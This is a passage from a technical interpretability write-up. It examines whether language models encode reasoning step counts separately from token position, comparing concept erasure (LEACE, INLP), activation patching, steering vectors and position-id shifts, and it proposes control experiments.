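Concept erasure has a similar aim, but it removes directions from activation space. Once fitted, it can process a new activation without being told its position. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what remains. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that does the job in one calculation:

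r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that three conditions are equivalent for a concept with distinct categories: no linear classifier can predict the category better than a constant guess under any of the usual convex loss functions, every category has the same average activation, and every coordinate has zero covariance with the category. LEACE meets these conditions with the smallest possible average change to the activations among methods that apply one fixed linear map and a shift. The guarantee is exact for the distribution used to fit LEACE, so it holds only approximately on new traces.

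INLP offers no such guarantee after a fixed number of rounds. *LEACE* compared the two methods on BERT, an earlier language model, by erasing 18 part-of-speech categories. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one.

A researcher can erase position with LEACE by using position bins as the categories. If t is instead treated as a single number, LEACE guarantees only that no linear regression can predict t with lower squared error than always guessing its average. Curved effects of position may then survive, as they did in the logarithm example.

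Regressing each activation dimension on position gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE when both use the same position terms. An appendix to *LEACE* proves that if the concept's value is known for every activation, the smallest change that removes all covariance with the concept is to subtract the least-squares prediction of the activation from the concept and keep the overall mean. Position is always known in a reasoning trace, so regression is usually the better choice.

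The difference between regression and LEACE matters most when the activation encodes only k. In the toy traces, regression on t then leaves 6% of the step variance. LEACE deletes the coordinate that encodes k completely if no other coordinate covaries with t. If a second coordinate encodes t, LEACE can use it to separate k from t and leaves the same 6% as regression.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which erases a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with another label. In the toy traces with one coordinate for k and one for t, using step number as that label would not recover the step information lost by erasing position. The method would have to multiply the surviving 6% by 17 to restore the original covariance, which would amplify any noise in that direction by the same factor.

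None of these methods prevents a nonlinear probe from recovering position. Suppose a coordinate equals t in half of the traces and −t in the other half. Its average is zero at every position, so a spline fit is flat, the covariance with t is zero, and both the spline and LEACE leave the coordinate unchanged. A probe that can square its input still recovers t exactly. Snoek and colleagues suggest using a nonlinear regression when the probe is nonlinear, which handles averages that curve with position but not this example.

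Even a linear score can retain some information about position. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, suppose a coordinate is 0 in every early activation, 1 in nine tenths of the late ones and −9 in the remaining tenth. Both groups average zero, but a randomly chosen late activation exceeds an early one on this coordinate 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

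*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Matched positions or labels borrowed from other traces are therefore better controls for a study that needs a nonlinear probe, because they do not depend on how the activations encode position.

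## Intervening to see whether the model uses a step count

A step signal that survives matching and residualization may still have no effect on what the model writes. Testing this requires changing the activation and checking whether the text changes in the way we would expect if the model used a step count.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. The researcher saves an activation from a source run, writes it over the activation at one token and layer of a target run, and lets the target continue. Steering adds a vector instead:

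h ← h + αs

Here s is usually the difference between two average activations, and α sets the strength.

A patch copies everything in the activation, including any position information, so separating step count from position depends on the choice of sources. Suppose two source traces have both reached token 120, one about to begin Step 4 and the other, with longer steps, about to begin Step 3. Patching them into the same target should have different effects if the model uses a step count, and the same effect if it uses only elapsed length. The predictions reverse for two sources that are both about to begin Step 3, one at token 80 and the other at token 120.

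The effect has to appear in something the model writes, such as which operation it performs next. The number in the next "Step" marker is a poor measure of it, because the model may just copy that number. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes attention heads that attend to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

### Telling a count from a place in a list

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) show how to separate such possibilities in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study of image description. They examined how Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text, keeps its place in a list. They gave it an image of six panels in a row, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked, for example, for the letter inside every heart. The model wrote the letters from left to right, separated by commas.

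In the main experiment, the source run had written two letters, from panels 2 and 4. The target run had written nothing yet, and its image was different, with the requested shape in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the activation at the source's last comma to the colon after "Answer" in the target, one layer at a time. The target's next letter depended on what the copied activation contained.

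| Content of the activation | Target's next answer | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Count: two answers written | Panel 3, the third match | 77.8% to 90.8% at layers 13 to 18 |
| Set: panels 2 and 4 finished | Panel 1, the first match | At most 1.2% at layers 20 and 21 |
| Ordinal position: finished up to panel 4 | Panel 6, the first match after panel 4 | 98.4% at layer 20, 97.6% at layer 21 |

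A probe may still be able to find the count at layer 20, but the model's next answer no longer follows it. The set prediction is the same as the target's answer without a patch, so the low figure at layers 20 and 21 rules out both that the patch set the count and that it did nothing.

The result for the count is confounded with token position. Each answer adds a letter and a comma, so the number of answers and the number of tokens written always rise together. The activation at layers 13 to 18 could encode either number. Longer separators in some of the source runs would change the number of tokens without changing the number of answers.

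The target would also go to panel 3 if it treated the number two as "start after panel 2". A related experiment with one written letter gives some evidence for this reading. Activations from layers 0 to 17 made the target skip its first match in 80.6% of pairs when that match was in panel 1, but in only 8.6% when it was in panel 2 and 4.7% when it was in panel 3. A target with matches in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6 would distinguish the two readings, because skipping two matches leads to panel 4 and starting after panel 2 leads to panel 3.

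The evidence for an ordinal position is much less vulnerable to the token-position confound. In another experiment, the model had written letters from panels 1 and 3 in the target run, and panel 4 was the next match. Gandikota and colleagues made a second image that swapped the letters of panels 3 and 4. They then had 16 attention heads use the keys from that image at the last written letter. The model skipped panel 4 in 84.2% of cases, as if it had already answered from there, compared with 0.0% when random heads from the same layers used the new keys. The text and token positions were identical, so elapsed length can't explain the change.

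This task is list completion, not chain-of-thought. The model can read each answer from the image without using the previous answers, and the panels have a fixed order, which a maths problem lacks. The study therefore doesn't show that models track steps when they reason, but its design can also be used to study chain-of-thought.

### An equivalent test for reasoning steps

A reasoning version needs a task whose steps have a known order and can be skipped. For example, the prompt could list eight pricing rules, named rather than numbered, and ask the model to apply the relevant ones in order. In the source run, rules 1, 6 and 7 apply, and the model has finished rules 1 and 6 in two steps of 60 tokens each. In the target run, rules 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 apply, and the model has not started. If steps usually take 40 tokens, the 120 tokens in the source run correspond to three ordinary steps.

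| What the copied activation supplies | Target's next rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 1 |
| The set of finished rules | 3 |
| A count of two finished steps | 4 |
| An elapsed length of 120 tokens | 5 |
| The source's own next rule | 7 |
| The last finished rule, 6 | 8 |

A second source could finish the same two rules in 80 tokens. If the target chooses rule 5 with the first source and rule 4 with the second, the model is using elapsed length. If it chooses rule 4 with both, a step count is the better explanation.

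The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. In the image study, patches from layer 30 onwards mostly made the target repeat the source's next letter. A late patch in a reasoning trace could likewise copy the next word without copying any record of progress, so a researcher should test every layer and choose the important ones using separate pairs.

A negative result would be hard to interpret if the target is already partway through its reasoning, because later tokens can still attend to the steps already written and recover the original count from them. Starting with an empty target avoids this, but it makes the source and target positions very different.

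### What steering reasoning length shows

The closest evidence for numbered reasoning steps comes from Sun and colleagues, who followed their step probes with steering experiments. Within each training prompt, they subtracted the activations before the steps from the activation before the final-answer marker, and averaged the differences:

s = average over k of [h(before the answer marker) − h(before Step k)]

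Adding this vector to either layers 13 to 17 or the last five layers made solutions shorter, and subtracting it made them longer. The length changed fairly steadily up to a strength of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 1% up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model began to repeat itself, so the extra length no longer meant extra reasoning.

Subtracting the GSM8K vector at the middle layers also raised accuracy on MATH-500, from 36.4% to 38.2%, a net gain of nine problems out of 500.

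These results are evidence that the model has a termination signal that can influence when it stops. They do not show that it has a step counter, because the answer marker comes after all the steps. In the toy trace, the five steps start at an average of 80 tokens and the answer marker comes at about token 200. The steering vector therefore combines readiness to answer with a shift of about 120 tokens and three steps. Adding any of these three components could shorten the solution if the model uses that component.

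The vector also contrasts activations just before the answer marker with activations just before "Step". Adding it in the last five layers may therefore do little more than make the answer marker more likely than "Step" to be the next token.

The paper is not entirely clear about when the steering took place. It reports steering at the token just before the answer marker, which would be too late to shorten the reasoning. But its estimate of the overhead from prolonging solutions is based on adding the vector at every generated token. Steering throughout the trace gives the vector many more ways to affect length.

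In the image study, patching a set of attention heads at the last written letter changed, without altering the count, whether the model stopped. The patch made a finished list continue in 100.0% of cases and an unfinished one stop in 96.8%. A reasoning model could control stopping in a similar way without having a step counter.

Other directions also change reasoning length. In *ThinkEdit* (2025), adding a reasoning-length direction made the reasoning longer in every model tested, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a "thinking progress vector" that also controls decoding. Since directions built for different purposes all affect length, a change in length can't show which quantity a direction represents.

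*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* found that steering towards longer reasoning lowered the score of the end-of-reasoning token and raised the scores of words associated with reflection. Multiplying the end-of-reasoning token's score by a constant gave unstable results, which the paper takes as evidence that steering changes a plan and not just the stopping decision. However, multiplication changes the score by a different amount at each token, so adding the average change that steering produced would be a fairer comparison.

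Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that depends more directly on step number. They averaged the activations before each step in correct solutions, then nudged a new solution's activations towards the average for the current step when they strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on six-step problems and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on shorter ones. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 six-step problems and five more out of 65 seven-step problems.

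This shows that the averages can be useful, but not that the step number makes them useful. Nudging Step 6 towards the average for Step 4, or towards one average for all steps, would test whether the step number matters. If accuracy rises just as much, the benefit comes from moving towards typical correct solutions.

### Directions to compare with the steering vector

Sun and colleagues do not report steering with a random direction or a position direction. Each of the following vectors would test a different explanation if the researcher gave it the same norm as the original vector and added it at the same tokens and layers.

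| Direction | How to build it | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Difference between two randomly chosen activations | Disturbing the model is enough to change its length |
| Position | Average activation at token t + 120 minus the average at token t, from text without steps | A later position is enough |
| Next token | Output weights for the answer marker minus those for "Step" | Steering mainly promotes the answer marker |
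| Step number | Activations before Step 4 minus those before Step 3, matched on t | The vector may work through a step count |

A random vector is a weak control because it is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. With 4,096 coordinates, its cosine similarity with such a direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. The difference between two real activations is a better control because it stays within the range of variation the model normally produces.

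Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a clear difference between intervening with a meaningful direction and with a random one. They gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model sentences about two people living in the capitals of two countries, and swapped the vectors that linked the first and second person to their countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, while interventions with random vectors left it at 97% or higher. When they swapped the vectors for both the people and the countries, accuracy returned to at least 97%, because the original pairs matched again.

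If a direction represents the step count, adding one step's worth of it should make the model behave as if it had completed one more step, whether its steps are short or long. Adding twice as much should have twice the effect. If the solution instead becomes shorter by a fixed number of tokens, elapsed length is the better explanation.

Another test is to remove the original vector's component along the position direction. If the effect remains, position is unlikely to be responsible. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the position direction may contain part of the termination signal.

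### Position differences between source and target

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* patched activations from written solutions to GSM8K problems into runs where the model was asked to answer immediately. A patch succeeded if the model then answered correctly. The success rate depended on where in the reasoning the activation came from.

| Part of the reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
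|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The paper concludes that useful information is concentrated in the early tokens. But every patch went into the last token of the direct-answer prompt, just before the model would begin its answer. The later a reasoning token comes, the further its original position is from that one. With a 179-token solution, the average distance is about 22 tokens for the first quarter and 157 for the last. An activation that carries information about a distant position may work less well where it is patched in.

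Position mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the results. When the patched Llama model wrote out full reasoning, its success rate fell from 67.1% for first-quarter patches to 55.9% for last-quarter patches. But when it wrote only an answer, the rate rose from 9.1% to 15.3%. If the mismatch only made patches less effective, both rates should have fallen. Late activations also led the model to answer without reasoning more often than early ones did, which fits the paper's interpretation that late activations are closer to a final answer.

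Disturbing the activations accounts for some of the successes. Replacing successful Llama patches with random vectors of equal norm still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. The model may already have been able to answer some of these problems directly.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) has the same mismatch. It copies attention-head outputs from every reasoning token into a single position after "The answer is".

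A better design would put neutral text before the direct question so that the question's last token falls at the same absolute position as the source token. Researchers could also patch the same activation into several targets with different amounts of neutral text. If patching succeeds less often as the distance between the source and target positions grows, position mismatch matters.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controlled its probes for position and also includes a useful check on its interventions. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction by subtracting half the average of the failed activations from the average of the successful ones. Rotating the last prompt activation towards this direction raised Llama's accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. Successful activations tend to come earlier, so these directions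 may contain position information. But a position component shared by all the questions should survive averaging, and using a direction averaged over each task's questions left accuracy at 46%. Shared position information alone therefore does not explain the gain.

### Shifting position ids

Another approach changes position without changing the text. Each token has a position id, a number that marks its place in the input. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) started these ids at values other than zero, which it calls phase shifting. In models that add a separate vector for each position, this directly tests whether absolute position affects the output.

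A uniform shift is much less useful with RoPE, because adding 200 to every position id leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that such a shift did not affect Llama 3's output for a short sentence, but multiplying the positions by a constant visibly changed it.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on a larger scale. Shifts that kept the distances between tokens the same changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from 21 models using RoPE or ALiBi, another distance-based scheme. In 12 models with absolute position embeddings, raising every position id by 256 changed between 70% and 100% of answers. These runs used 32-bit numbers. In a 16-bit format, rounding errors lowered the accuracy of ALiBi models by 28 to 36 percentage points at a shift of 1,024, so a shift test should use 32-bit precision.

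If a RoPE model's output stays the same when only the position ids change, the model may still use absolute position, because its activations also reflect the number of earlier tokens, which has not changed. A study of step number therefore has to vary the position ids and the number of tokens separately.

| Change | Distances between the original tokens | Number of earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
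| Add 40 to every id | Same | Same |
| Add 40 to the ids from the current step onwards | Larger across the gap | Same |
| Insert 40 filler tokens but keep the original tokens' ids | Same | 40 more |
| Insert 40 filler tokens and renumber normally | Larger across the gap | 40 more |

None of these changes adds a reasoning step, so a step probe's estimate should stay the same. If the estimate changes but the model's next operation and remaining length do not, the model probably does not use whatever changed the estimate. The third version must give some tokens duplicate position ids, which the model did not see in training, so a control should duplicate position ids in ordinary text to measure how much damage this causes.

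Feng and Steinhardt used a more selective version with RoPE. They kept the activations for the two people fixed and gradually moved their position ids past each other. If the model had used those ids to link people to countries, its answers should have switched, but the probabilities hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect that favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person it belonged to.

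One could use the same method to swap the position ids of two completed reasoning steps without changing their activations. This would test whether the model uses the steps' relative positions to determine what comes next. It could not rule out that the model uses position information already stored in the activations, because that information moves with them.
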